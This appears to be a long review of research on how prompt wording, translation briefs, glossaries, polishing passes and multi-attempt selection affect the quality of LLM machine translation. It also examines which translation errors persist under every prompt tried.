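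Changing the judge can also affect the scores. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge and got almost the same accuracies, but both judges were given the correct answer. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used judges without reference translations and found that scores for translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, depended on the judge model. The 10% of translations that the stronger judge rated riskiest contained only 47.3% of the major errors a human reader had found. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the same answer under two judge prompts with the same meaning on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven of ten. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the disagreement justifies trying more than one judge prompt.

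How a judge treats added text depends largely on its instructions. The judge prompt in *North Small Translate* (2026) includes the translation guidelines along with the source and the output, so the judge can count a breach of the guidelines as an error. WMT adopted the same principle for its human evaluation in 2026. A prompt that produces pinyin under a headline therefore scores worse if the guidelines ask for the translation only. If the judge is told to ignore everything but the translation, as in the question-answering study, the pinyin doesn't affect the score, and the gap between the prompts shrinks toward the first bracket of the formula.

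A smaller gap between prompts in a judge's scores can mean that the translations were alike, or only that the judge did not detect their differences. Giving the judge the same translation with and without pinyin would show which applies. If the score changes, it reflects more than the translation.

### Differences that readers notice

Scoring doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures how the combined influence of input words changes inside a model after a small edit to the prompt, which requires no judge or reference answer. Across 50 open models, such edits had less effect in larger models, after fine-tuning, and when the prompt included sample answers. A change inside the model doesn't always alter the output, so these results are weak evidence of how many translations would differ.

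Human ratings are more direct evidence than automatic scores. *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?* had 132 native speakers of Czech rate the naturalness and grammar of marketing and literary texts that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 had translated from Spanish. They rated translations from simple prompts reliably higher than those from detailed ones. The annotators in the study by Lai and Li, by contrast, preferred GPT-5.2's translations from a fuller prompt. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, languages and text types all differ. In both studies, readers preferred the translations from one kind of prompt, and a scoring artifact in BLEU or COMET can't explain that preference.

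In both studies, the prompts whose translations readers could tell apart differed in how much they told the model about the task. When Lai and Li changed only the language of the prompt, quality stayed about the same. Misspelled instructions also left most translations intact. On this evidence, rewording a request mostly changes the text around the translation, but changing what the request asks for can change the translation.

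## Errors that a fuller brief removes, and those it leaves

Fu and colleagues told the chatbots only which languages to translate between. A professional translator usually also learns what the text is, who will read it, where it will appear and what it is for. Translators call this information a brief. If a fault in register, style or headline form arose because the model lacked this information, adding a brief to the prompt should remove it.

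### Four editorials and four prompts

Lai and Li tested this with GPT-5.2, which translated four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into simplified Chinese. The editorials were 460 to 648 words long and dealt with Meta's market power, digital rights, pensions and the cost of living. The researchers used four prompts:

| Prompt | What it told the model |
|---|---|
| Plain | Translate the Spanish text into simplified Chinese |
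| Role | You are an expert news translator who specialises in editorials; write accurate, fluent and stylistically appropriate Chinese |
| Context | This is an *El País* editorial on a named subject, with a sentence of background |
| Brief | The role and the context, plus the readers (Chinese people interested in world affairs) and the purpose (to convey the author's opinion and arguments accurately) |

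They wrote each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which gave 48 translations. Two annotators with professional experience in the language pair marked errors separately using MQM, then met to agree on a single list. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one. The error counts below are totals for the 12 translations made with each prompt.

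| | Plain | Role | Context | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward style | 38 | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| Unidiomatic style | 38 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Punctuation | 16 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Grammar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistranslation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All errors | 95 | 89 | 84 | 78 |
| Average MQM score | 7.84 | 8.35 | 8.30 | 8.66 |
| BLEU | 48.80 | 48.28 | 48.37 | 46.59 |

"Awkward" here means a clumsy phrase or sentence. "Unidiomatic" means wording that a Chinese editorial writer would not choose, even if the sentence is well formed. The brief halved the awkward errors but left the unidiomatic ones unchanged. Lai and Li suggest that a brief conveys the general register of a text but doesn't help the model find the natural Chinese expression for a particular phrase.

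Most of the gain in the MQM score came from a drop in major style errors, from 2.0 per translation with the plain prompt to 0.5 with the brief. Each of these errors lowers the score by half a point, so the drop accounts for 0.75 of the 0.82 points gained. Translations had about six other errors each with either prompt.

Punctuation errors barely changed, but none of the prompts mentioned punctuation. The result therefore doesn't show whether a stated rule, such as putting 《 》 around the titles of laws, would have reduced these errors.

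The mistranslations are harder to interpret. The plain prompt produced none, and each of the others produced three. A role or a brief may encourage freer wording, which carries more risk of error. Three errors in 12 translations could also be one mistake in one editorial, repeated in all three prompt languages.

The language of the prompt made no significant difference. Translations averaged 8.33 with English and Spanish prompts and 8.20 with Chinese ones.

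The study covers one model and four texts, all from the opinion pages of one newspaper. The annotators kept only their agreed list, so nobody can calculate how often they initially agreed. Their initial agreement matters because the main finding depends on the distinction between "awkward" and "unidiomatic", which two careful readers could easily apply differently.

The significance tests also look stronger than they are. The brief scored higher than the plain prompt in all 12 comparisons, with a p-value of 0.0005 before correction for multiple tests. But those comparisons come from four editorials in three prompt languages, and since the prompt language hardly mattered, they are closer to four independent observations than to 12. With four pairs, the same test can't produce a p-value below 0.125. The brief still scored higher on every editorial, and on average at each of the four paragraph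 positions.

### Why BLEU ranked the prompts the other way round

BLEU ranked the four prompts in exactly the reverse of the human order, and so did BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the output with the reference. Lai and Li attribute this to having only one reference translation per editorial. When a brief moves the wording towards a different register, every departure from the reference lowers the score, even if readers prefer the new wording.

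The headline about chocolate in the financial news study shows how this can happen. The reference is "The Massive Shortfall of Chocolate", and the chatbot wrote "There is a severe shortage of chocolate". Many editors would prefer "Severe chocolate shortage", which is shorter and reads like a headline. But that version shares only the word "chocolate" with the reference, while the chatbot's sentence shares the two-word run "of chocolate".

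The largest gap between prompts in Lai and Li's study was only 2.2 BLEU points, and neither BLEU nor the annotators showed a clear difference between the role prompt and the context prompt. The reversal is weak evidence on its own, but Merx and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Adding instructions about purpose lowered chrF++ by 3.7 to 11.1 points in five languages but generally raised the ratings from their language-model judge.

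The judge and COMET disagreed most on informal text. For 21% to 50% of the sentences from conversations and social media, the judge preferred the translation made with instructions while COMET preferred the other one. For how-to guides and web pages, the figure was closer to 10%. The reference translations were rather formal, so an instruction to write casually moved the output away from them. A team that chooses its prompt by BLEU or COMET may therefore reject a useful brief.

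### A brief that did not help

*Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (He, 2024) reports no benefit from a brief. The May 2023 version of GPT-4 translated one popular science article about time travel from English into Chinese. Four university lecturers then graded the outputs alongside a published human translation, without knowing which was which.

| Version | Overall grade (out of 10) | Ten passage grades added up (out of 100) |
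|---|---|---|
| Published human translation | 7.5 | 70.25 |
| GPT-4, translator role | 5.75 | 54.25 |
| GPT-4, author role | 5.5 | 52.25 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 4.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4, brief | 4.5 | 51.5 |

The four lecturers' passage grades averaged one point lower for the brief than for the basic prompt, but two lecturers gave the brief six points less, one gave it two points more, and one gave it six points more. The brief also had the lowest BLEU and COMET scores, though the differences were not significant. These results do not show that the brief helped, and they are only weak evidence that it did harm.

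Several differences could explain why GPT-5.2 gained from a brief and GPT-4 didn't. The basic prompt in the time travel study already said that the translation was for professional use, so the brief had less to add. That brief also didn't give the model a role. In Lai and Li's study, the role alone produced 0.5 of the 0.8 points gained, and He's best prompt gave GPT-4 the role of a professional translator.

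One model is also much newer than the other and is probably better at following a prompt with several parts. The scoring methods differ too. Two annotators who list every error can detect that a text has one or two fewer clumsy sentences, but such a small improvement may not change an overall grade from 1 to 10.

Chance could also have affected the ranking of the four prompts, because the lecturers graded only one output per prompt. The prompts ended with "Top p=0.5", a setting that limits which words a model can choose from. Typing it into the chat window probably did not change the setting, so a second run might have produced a different ranking.

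The article says that no one knows whether time travel is "physically possible", and all four GPT-4 versions translated "physically" too literally, as 物理上 ("in terms of physics"). The human translator wrote 技术上 ("technically"), which one lecturer found more accurate and easier to understand. Like the unidiomatic phrases in the editorials, this weakness appeared however much the prompt said about the readers.

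### Which texts need a brief

The effect of a brief also depends on the kind of text. Merx and colleagues had their judge score how well each translation suited its stated purpose, from 0 to 100, which they call adaptedness. The table shows how much the score changed when Gemma 3 27B received instructions:

| Kind of text | French | Indonesian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +21.0 | +26.1 | +19.9 |
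| Speech | +12.4 | +16.2 | +11.6 |
| Literature | +7.7 | +12.0 | +8.0 |
| News | −1.1 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

A model that writes in a news style by default gains little from being told to. On this evidence, a brief would do little to improve the register of the long passages in the financial news test set. Lai and Li's texts also came from a newspaper, but they were editorials, which argue a case, so their tone matters more than that of a report on interest rates.

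Headlines may differ from both, because the model's default style fits them badly. If briefs help most where the default is wrong, the single word "headline" could improve the translation of the line about chocolate more than a paragraph about the newspaper would. None of these studies tested headlines separately, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Merx and colleagues found that most of a brief's benefit came from describing the situation ("this is a conversation between friends") rather than from orders such as "use an informal tone". With Gemma 3 12B, instructions raised adaptedness by an average of 11.1 points. Five sample translations of similar sentences raised it by 2.9, and showing the model the surrounding paragraph lowered it by 2.5.

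The paragraph helped when Gemma 3 27B first summarised it in a short brief, then translated with that brief in the prompt. Adaptedness rose by 6.5 points, but fell by 2.3 when the model simply received the paragraph with the sentence marked. The model's own brief gave 71% of the benefit of one checked by a person, and Gemma 4 31B's gave 80%. A newspaper could similarly have the model write a brief from an article before translating its headline.

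These scores are biased towards translations made with the instruction, because the judge measured every translation against it, including those made without it. That is the right way to test whether a model can follow a brief, but it doesn't show that the translations made without one were bad.

Even a very short piece of information can help a little. Nguyen and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning for Translation*, told GPT-4o mini which field a text came from, which was biomedicine for English and Chinese and news for English and German. COMET scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points across the four directions. With a deliberately false label, scores stayed within 0.1 points of those from the plain prompt, so the gain came from the information and not from the extra words.

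### A second pass over the draft

The 40 or so unidiomatic errors that remained under every one of Lai and Li's prompts resemble what translators call translationese, wording that follows the source so literally that it sounds unnatural. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this fault directly in *Lost in Literalism*. In one of their examples, a model translated "suffer" in "cats suffer night blindness" as 遭受, which Chinese writers use for losses and disasters. The usual verb for getting an illness is 患上.

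The researchers collected 200 English documents to translate into Chinese and 100 German ones to translate into English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each worked with three prompts. The plain one just asked for a translation. A second one added that the result should be fluent, accurate and typical of the target language in expression and style. The polishing prompt made the same demands, but it supplied the source with a first draft and asked the model to polish the draft. Three expert translators then marked every unnatural stretch. The table gives the average share of the text that they marked:

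| Model and direction | Plain | With style instruction | Polished draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English to Chinese | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| GPT-4, German to English | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5, English to Chinese | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5, German to English | 21% | 22% | 20% |

Polishing gave the best result in all four rows. The paper's most striking result is a larger drop, from 43% to 25%, in the share of GPT-4's documents with serious translationese after polishing. A document counted as serious if more than a fifth of it was unnatural. GPT-4's average for translation into Chinese was right at that threshold before polishing, so a modest improvement could move many documents across it.

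Li and colleagues conclude that style instructions don't reliably help, and that asking a model to "translate" leads it to translate literally, while asking it to "polish" avoids this. The averages support this for GPT-3.5 and for German. For GPT-4 into Chinese, however, the style instruction alone achieved about half of the improvement. Polishing also changes both the verb in the prompt and the number of attempts the model gets. Asking the model to translate again with its first draft in view would separate these two effects.

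The researchers trace the unnatural phrasing to training. In samples from a widely used set of translation examples, 40% of the Chinese translations and 34% of the English ones were unnatural in more than a fifth of their text. The researchers had GPT-4 polish about 31,600 such examples and trained small models on the result. Experts ranked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B for naturalness in Chinese, with 1 as the best rank. The version trained on polished examples averaged 1.4, the one trained on the originals 2.3, and the one trained on GPT-4's direct translations 2.2.

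This is good evidence that literal examples make a small model translate literally, but weaker evidence about GPT-4, because the researchers could not inspect or change GPT-4's training data.

Lai and Li's role prompt, which resembled the style instruction in asking for fluent and stylistically appropriate Chinese, didn't reduce the unidiomatic errors in the editorials. Polishing the translations in a second pass is more promising. It reduced GPT-4's unnatural text in Chinese by about 30% compared with the plain prompt and by about a sixth compared with the style instruction. If GPT-5.2 responded in the same way, polishing would remove roughly seven to 12 of the 40 errors. That is a rough estimate from an older model and different texts, and a direct test would take few resources.

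Extra steps don't always help, though. Nguyen and Xu also tried a prompt that took GPT-4o mini through analysis, drafting and checking before it gave a translation. COMET scores fell by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all four directions (English to and from German and Chinese). They note that the reasoning sometimes made the output wordy, which may explain part of the drop.

For a strong recent model, the gain can be small. *North Small Translate* reports that an optional mode in which Cohere's model takes additional steps raised the judge's average score on the 2026 WMT texts from 83.6 to 84.4. After human evaluators found that an early version handled tone and idioms poorly, Cohere addressed both mainly through training, and built a set of 512,000 translated sentences for idioms alone.

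If polishing removes an error, the model was able to avoid it but needed more than one request to do so. The same error would therefore count as persistent in a benchmark that allows only one request and as prompt-fixable in one that allows two. A polished version also needs a new check against the source, because a smoother sentence can lose part of the meaning, and *Lost in Literalism* compares the three prompts only on naturalness.

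### Terms and names

No request for better style tells a model what a company calls itself in Chinese. A glossary does. It is a list of terms with their required translations, which the user puts in the prompt. *North Small Translate* includes a test of how well systems use the required terms:

| System | Terminology score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91.2 |
| North Small Translate | 89.7 |
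| Command A+ | 68.7 |
| DeepL | 47.8 |
| Google Translate | 38.1 |

The two translation services don't work from an ordinary prompt, so their scores may mostly reflect how often they happen to choose the required term on their own. Cohere built North Small Translate on Command A+ and trained it to follow glossaries, among other things. The 21-point gap between North Small Translate and Command A+ suggests that failure to use a supplied term is partly a fault of the model, which a longer glossary wouldn't fix.

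Small models can be much worse at following a glossary. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) reports that versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters used the right specialist term only about 40% to 55% of the time, even with a proper glossary. They used the glossary's translations 77% to 96% of the time when it contained random words from the text, but these were mostly common words that the models would probably have translated that way anyway. Reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for good outputs, then raised the accuracy substantially.

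Given these results, a glossary would probably fix the wrong terms in the financial news study, at least with a current model, but some would be easier to fix than others. "Bracket creep" is a good candidate. The English sentence explains that taxpayers move into higher brackets as prices rise, so the chatbot had the meaning but not the established Chinese term, 税级攀升, which a glossary would supply.

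The brewer AB InBev should be easier still, because the name can't be mistaken for an ordinary word. The glossary only has to give 百威英博. Target is riskier because its name is also an ordinary word. Translating "Target" as 塔吉特 is right for the headline about the store stabbings, but in "Target misses sales target" the glossary entry should apply only to the first word. Cohere trained its model to avoid a related error, copying glossary entries that a text doesn't call for, by adding irrelevant terms to the glossary for half of the training documents.

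A tester could ask the model separately for AB InBev's Chinese name to find out whether a glossary supplied a new name or only cued one the model had already learned.

Longer financial texts remain difficult. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with whole finance documents in English and traditional Chinese, and a dictionary that can list several translations for one term, from which the system has to choose the one that fits. Semenov and colleagues found that a proper glossary consistently improved both the terms and the overall translation, and that random words helped less. Systems scored close to the maximum on single sentences but still fell short on the finance documents.

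## Errors that remain under every prompt tried

A brief or a glossary helps when the model lacks information about the job, but some errors occur even when the passage contains everything a translator needs. In the financial news study, for example, a translation omitted the words "hotter-than-expected" from a sentence on economic data.

Few researchers test for persistent errors under many prompts. Most write one careful prompt, run it once and count the errors. Their counts are upper limits on the number of persistent errors, because any error that appears under every prompt also appears under the one they tested.

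The largest recent set of human judgments has this limitation too, because Kocmi and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same kind of request when they evaluated 60 systems at WMT in 2025. They also made the test harder than in earlier years. They used a neural network to predict from the source text alone how difficult each document would be to translate, then kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech recordings. For 2026, WMT let the builders of its specialised test suites specify the prompt, so a suite can now compare several prompts.

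### What still goes wrong

A model can omit part of the source because nothing in how it generates text checks that every part has been translated. The sentence around the gap usually reads smoothly, so a reader who doesn't compare it with the source won't notice. *Hy-MT3* reports that 21.2% of the translations Tencent's previous model made of 5,000 real-world texts contained omissions or additions. On the same texts, the new model cut that share by 74%, to between 5% and 6%, so better training removed most of these errors. A better prompt might have removed some of them too, but Tencent didn't test that.

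Wrong senses often occur when a word's most common meaning in the training data isn't the one in the passage. Classical Chinese is an extreme case because many characters have changed meaning over two thousand years. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* warns that models may default to the modern meaning. To test whether metrics detect this error, the researchers altered a translation so that a man "looking very serious" became "looking very colorful". They don't report how often current models make this mistake. For modern text, Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of its previous model's outputs and says the new model reduced mistranslations by 43%. That would leave about a third of the outputs with some kind of mistranslation, and only some of those errors would be wrong senses.

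Figurative language is hard for a similar reason. A word-for-word version of an idiom is usually a grammatical sentence, so it doesn't look wrong. DFKI, a German research centre, contributed one of the six test suites at WMT in 2025, with 465 handwritten English–Russian test items covering 55 linguistic phenomena. The best systems rephrased difficult passages more naturally than before, but they still translated set phrases rigidly, copied English word order and misused verb forms, much as beginners do in translation courses.

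Avoiding errors and writing idiomatically seem to be partly separate skills. For English–Serbian, a researcher with translation experience reread 40 documents and marked the errors. She or he also marked passages that departed from the source, kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural:

| Translation | Words in errors | Words in idiomatic passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 3.6% |
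| Human translator | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| GemTrans | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude 4 | 15.2% | 0.3% |

GemTrans, which finished in the middle of the official ranking, had the most idiomatic passages but also more errors than the leaders. The last column reflects one person's taste, and nobody asked the models for idiomatic Serbian, so instructions to write it might narrow the gaps.

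Even strong systems know the specialised terms of some fields better than those of others. Two of the suites tested English–Icelandic terms without a glossary, one from European Economic Area regulations and one from sports such as football and chess. ONLINE-G, an anonymous online translation service, ranked first on the regulations and ninth on sports. GPT-4.1, which tied for second among the systems in the human evaluation, ranked tenth on the regulations and fourth on sports. A plausible explanation is that ONLINE-G had trained on more of the relevant law. If so, general translation ability is a poor predictor of whether a model knows a particular field's terms.

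Gender is a less clear case. The English sentence "I was disappointed" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but Russian and Serbian usually mark it on the verb or adjective. Another suite scored systems' translations of 1,000 first-person product reviews from −100 (all feminine) to 100 (all masculine). Most systems leaned towards the masculine, and none towards the feminine. Seven systems in each language pair scored between −10 and 10, but even these favored different genders for different products.

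If a review doesn't reveal the writer's gender, a translation can correctly use either masculine or feminine forms, so the tendency to use masculine forms is a bias across many texts, not an error in any one of them. Stating the writer's gender in the prompt would supply the missing information. But a translation that switches from feminine to masculine forms for the same writer is wrong regardless of the writer's gender.

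### Languages with little training data

A model trained on little text in a language has few examples from which to learn its vocabulary and grammar. Some human ratings from 2025 show how much this still mattered. The translations are all from English, scored from 0 to 100.

| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.9 |
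| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | not scored | 7.7 |

Different annotators worked on each language, so only comparisons within a row are safe. In Chinese the three models are within about three points of one another, but in Icelandic they are 30 points apart. If Claude 4 makes an error in Icelandic, we therefore can't infer much about how well models in general could translate the same sentence.

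When translating into Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, the formal variety used in news and official documents. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, nearly matched the human translator. Each model was tested with only one set-up, so it is unclear from these scores whether a more explicit request for the Egyptian dialect would have helped the others.

When translating into Maasai, systems often wrote Swahili instead, which is a clear failure. The Maasai scores, however, are weak evidence about the models. The human translation also scored below 10, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17), so either the human translation was very poor or the scoring was unreliable.

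More recent results suggest that many of these failures aren't permanent. Tencent tested its models on 64 lower-resource languages paired with Chinese, using its own scoring method, TransRubric, which averages the scores of two language-model judges. From one generation to the next, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.9 to 91.5, and the 1.8-billion-parameter model's rose from 24.4 to 73.5. Since the sizes didn't change, the older models' failures came from their training rather than a lack of capacity.

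The same tests include 20 language pairs from WMT's 2026 task, on which GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 89.5 and the largest Hy-MT3 model averaged 85.6. Tencent left out three target languages (Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami), so these averages exclude some of the smallest languages in the task.

### Slang, misspellings and the rules for them

Models can mistranslate informal writing even in a major language. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* quotes a French post that begins "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila", a phonetic spelling of "Thomas, please leave Nabila". Gemma 2 9B translated *stoplé* as "stopped". Adding twelve rules for informal text to the prompt didn't correct the mistake, because none of them included the word's meaning.

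Whether the English should also be misspelled is a separate question, and human translators have worked under conflicting rules. The paper compares the instructions behind four collections of social media translations:

| In the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched words ("goooaaal") | Standard spelling | Stretch the translation | Stretch the translation | Stretch the translation |
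| Abbreviations ("gonna", "u") | Write out | Write out | Write out | Use an informal equivalent |
| Acronyms ("TBH") | Usually write out | Usually write out | Use an equivalent | Use an equivalent |
| Hashtags | Copy | Copy | Translate | Translate if part of the sentence |

RoCS-MT and PFSMB agree on only five of the twelve features the researchers compared. The PFSMB reference for the post about Nabila begins "Thomas plizz leave nabila". "Plizz" would be an error under the RoCS-MT rules, and the standard spelling "please" loses the writer's style under the PFSMB rules, but "stopped" is wrong under both.

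Gemma's COMET score rose on all four collections when the researchers put each collection's own rules into the prompt. The largest gain was about nine points on MMTC, mostly because the prompt fixed one error by telling the model to keep usernames, which it otherwise dropped. On RoCS-MT, the matching rules added only 0.2 points, because Gemma already standardised most informal text without being told. Rules from the other collections lowered the score there.

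The rules also caused new mistakes. When Gemma was asked to preserve abbreviations, it wrote "my life is sad rn now", which repeats "now" because "rn" means "right now". Some of the rules also conflict. A model can't easily correct all spelling and keep stretched words, so failing to do both isn't good evidence of a weakness in the model.

One test suite at WMT 2025 used Reddit posts with non-standard spelling and scored the translations with COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The metric sometimes gave higher scores to translations that copied a word such as "mooooorreeee" unchanged from the English. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for Russian in the human evaluation but 13th on this suite. The drop may be due more to the metric than to the translations, because COMET-Kiwi also gave its lowest scores to the least standard wording in the experiment with Gemma.

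For 2026, WMT planned to test whether systems can reproduce slang, stretched words and expressive punctuation when instructed to. That settles the dispute over whether a standardised translation is an error, because for each text it is one only if the instruction ruled it out.

### One passage, four models

An error that persists in one model may be absent from another. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) looked for such differences in 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture in Pali, which Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each translated into English.

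Checking 6,800 translations by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers first looked for unusual ones. Each passage had three published human translations. A neural network turned these and the model's version into lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in space. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert m-\bar r\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\lVert r_1-\bar r\rVert+\lVert r_2-\bar r\rVert+\lVert r_3-\bar r\rVert\right)}$$

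where $m$ is the model's translation, $r_1$ to $r_3$ are the human ones and $\bar r$ is their average. A drift of 1 means that the model's version is about as far from the center as the human versions are. Three language-model judges examined the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 and found major errors in 169 of them. A major error had to mislead the reader about the meaning.

In one example, the tempter Māra has failed to sway the Buddha, and his daughters promise to catch the Buddha like a wild elephant and bring him under Māra's power. In one model's translation, they tell Māra "we will bind you", which makes Māra the captive. The English is fluent, so a reader would need the source to notice the mistake.

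The 169 major errors fell on 150 passages:

| Models with a major error | Passages |
|---|---|
| One | 132 |
| Two | 17 |
| Three | 1 |
| All four | 0 |

Metzger and colleagues conclude that many of the failures don't come from source passages that are impossible to translate, and the breakdown by error type supports this. Omission was the most common major error, but Grok 4.3 produced 48 of the 52 cases. The other three models translated the same scripture and produced only four in total.

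The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors, so at most nine passages could have had a major error from all four models. The passages also clearly differ in difficulty. If each model's errors had fallen on passages at random, about four passages would have had errors from more than one model, but the audit found 18.

Many companion translations also went unjudged. Of the 600 translations of the 150 passages, 322 had a drift of 1.5 or less and were not judged. The judges found major errors in 169 of the other 278 and no major errors in the remaining 109. Those 109 translations can cover at most 109 passages, so at least 41 of the 150 passages have no translation that the judges found free of major errors.

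Most of the 322 unjudged translations are probably sound. One of the researchers checked 200 translations with low drift and found major errors in three. At that rate, about five of the unjudged translations would have major errors. The rate may be higher for passages that another model got wrong, but even a rate five times as high would give only about 24, too few to make failure by all four models common.

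The judges were only moderately reliable. On a sample of 300 translations, they found 10 of the 15 major errors that the researcher had marked, and five of the 15 "major" labels they assigned were too severe.

The audit also used only one prompt, with no examples and with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Each request contained several passages, which may have led models to cut some of them short. Sending Grok one passage at a time would show how many of its 48 omissions were due to this grouping. Until someone tries that, the omissions can't be counted as persistent errors.

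### Several attempts at one text

An error is persistent if it appeared under every prompt tried in an experiment. Calling it intrinsic makes the stronger claim that the model as trained can't produce a correct translation. One answer per prompt isn't enough to establish this, because a model that usually gets a sentence wrong may sometimes get it right.

Suppose a model translates a difficult sentence correctly with probability $p$, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one correct version in $k$ attempts is

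$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance that eight attempts include a correct translation is 57%, but a tester who tries the sentence only once would probably call it a failure. Someone still has to pick out the correct translation. If a program chooses one of the eight at random, the user gets a correct translation only 10% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

The 2025 results show a similar gap between the best translation available for a passage and the one a single system produces. For most passages, at least one system's translation scored 90 or more, but even the best system in a language often scored lower. Part of this gap is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, a perfect selector choosing among all the systems' translations would probably have beaten every individual system.

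The University of Amsterdam's entry at WMT in 2026 tried to exploit this. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes how Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated every text eight times. After the first attempt, each prompt contained the model's latest version and an instruction to improve it. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the versions in pairs, and the one with the best win-loss record became the final translation. Gemini judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, because a judge may favor whichever version comes first. The procedure takes 142 comparisons per text.

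The team tested the selection step on translations from WMT in 2025 that people had already scored. For each source text, the judge received eight translations from different systems. A random choice would find the one with the highest human score 12.5% of the time:

| Selector | Into Chinese | Into Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from any judge | 22.2% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, as used in the entry | 20.2% | 36.0% |
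| MetricX-24 XXL, a neural metric | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The judges were clearly better than chance, but they missed the top-rated translation most of the time. A miss doesn't always matter much, since the second-best translation may be nearly as good. The human scores are also uncertain. Annotators' scores had a correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, which may explain part of the difference between the two columns.

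People also find it difficult to choose the better translation. In Tencent's tests, ten professional annotators scored Chinese–English translations, and their preferences between two versions matched the experts' final scores an average of only 54.7% of the time.

The test may also overstate how well the method works, because eight systems produce more varied translations than one model revising its own work. The judge's task in the actual entry was probably harder. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini and six target languages, repeated revision followed by selection scored higher than either revision alone or selection among independent attempts. However, the winners were chosen with COMET-Kiwi and scored partly with the related metric COMET, so some of the gain may reflect only what the two metrics have in common.

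### Three causes and how to tell them apart

Persistent errors have at least three possible causes. The model may lack the necessary knowledge, such as the meaning of *stoplé*. It may have the knowledge but not use it while translating. Or it may produce a good translation among several candidates, but the system may return a worse one.

Two tests help separate these causes. One is to ask the model about the difficult point separately from the translation, for example "What does *stoplé* mean in a French text message?" or "In this verse, who will be tied up?" The other is to collect many attempts and have someone who knows both languages read them all.

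| Cause | Direct question | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong answer | No correct translation, except by a lucky guess |
| Knowledge not used | Right answer | Correct translations are rare or absent |
| Poor selection | Usually the right answer | A correct translation is there, but the system returned another |

The direct question should be open-ended, because a question that offers two answers gives the model an even chance of guessing correctly. It should also come in a separate conversation, so that the earlier mistranslation doesn't influence the answer.

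Adding the missing fact to the prompt is less informative. If the translation improves, the model could use the fact, but it may have already known it and only needed a reminder. If the translation doesn't improve, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Letting a model reason in writing before it translates can also reveal unused knowledge. The reasoning adds no new facts, so any real improvement must come from what the model had already learned. Tencent ran the same models with and without reasoning on the 2026 WMT texts, and on translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese. It scored the results with TransRubric and with GEMBA, a simpler method that used a different judge. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then with it.

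| Model | WMT 2026, TransRubric | WMT 2026, GEMBA | Mandarin pairs, TransRubric | Mandarin pairs, GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.7 → 92.6 | 79.2 → 83.5 | 70.7 → 92.2 | 62.1 → 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 85.9 → 89.5 | 81.6 → 83.0 | 76.9 → 90.9 | 68.5 → 68.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 → 84.1 | 77.7 → 80.2 | 50.7 → 73.1 | 55.4 → 55.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.4 → 66.2 | 65.0 → 66.1 | 31.9 → 32.8 | 38.9 → 38.9 |

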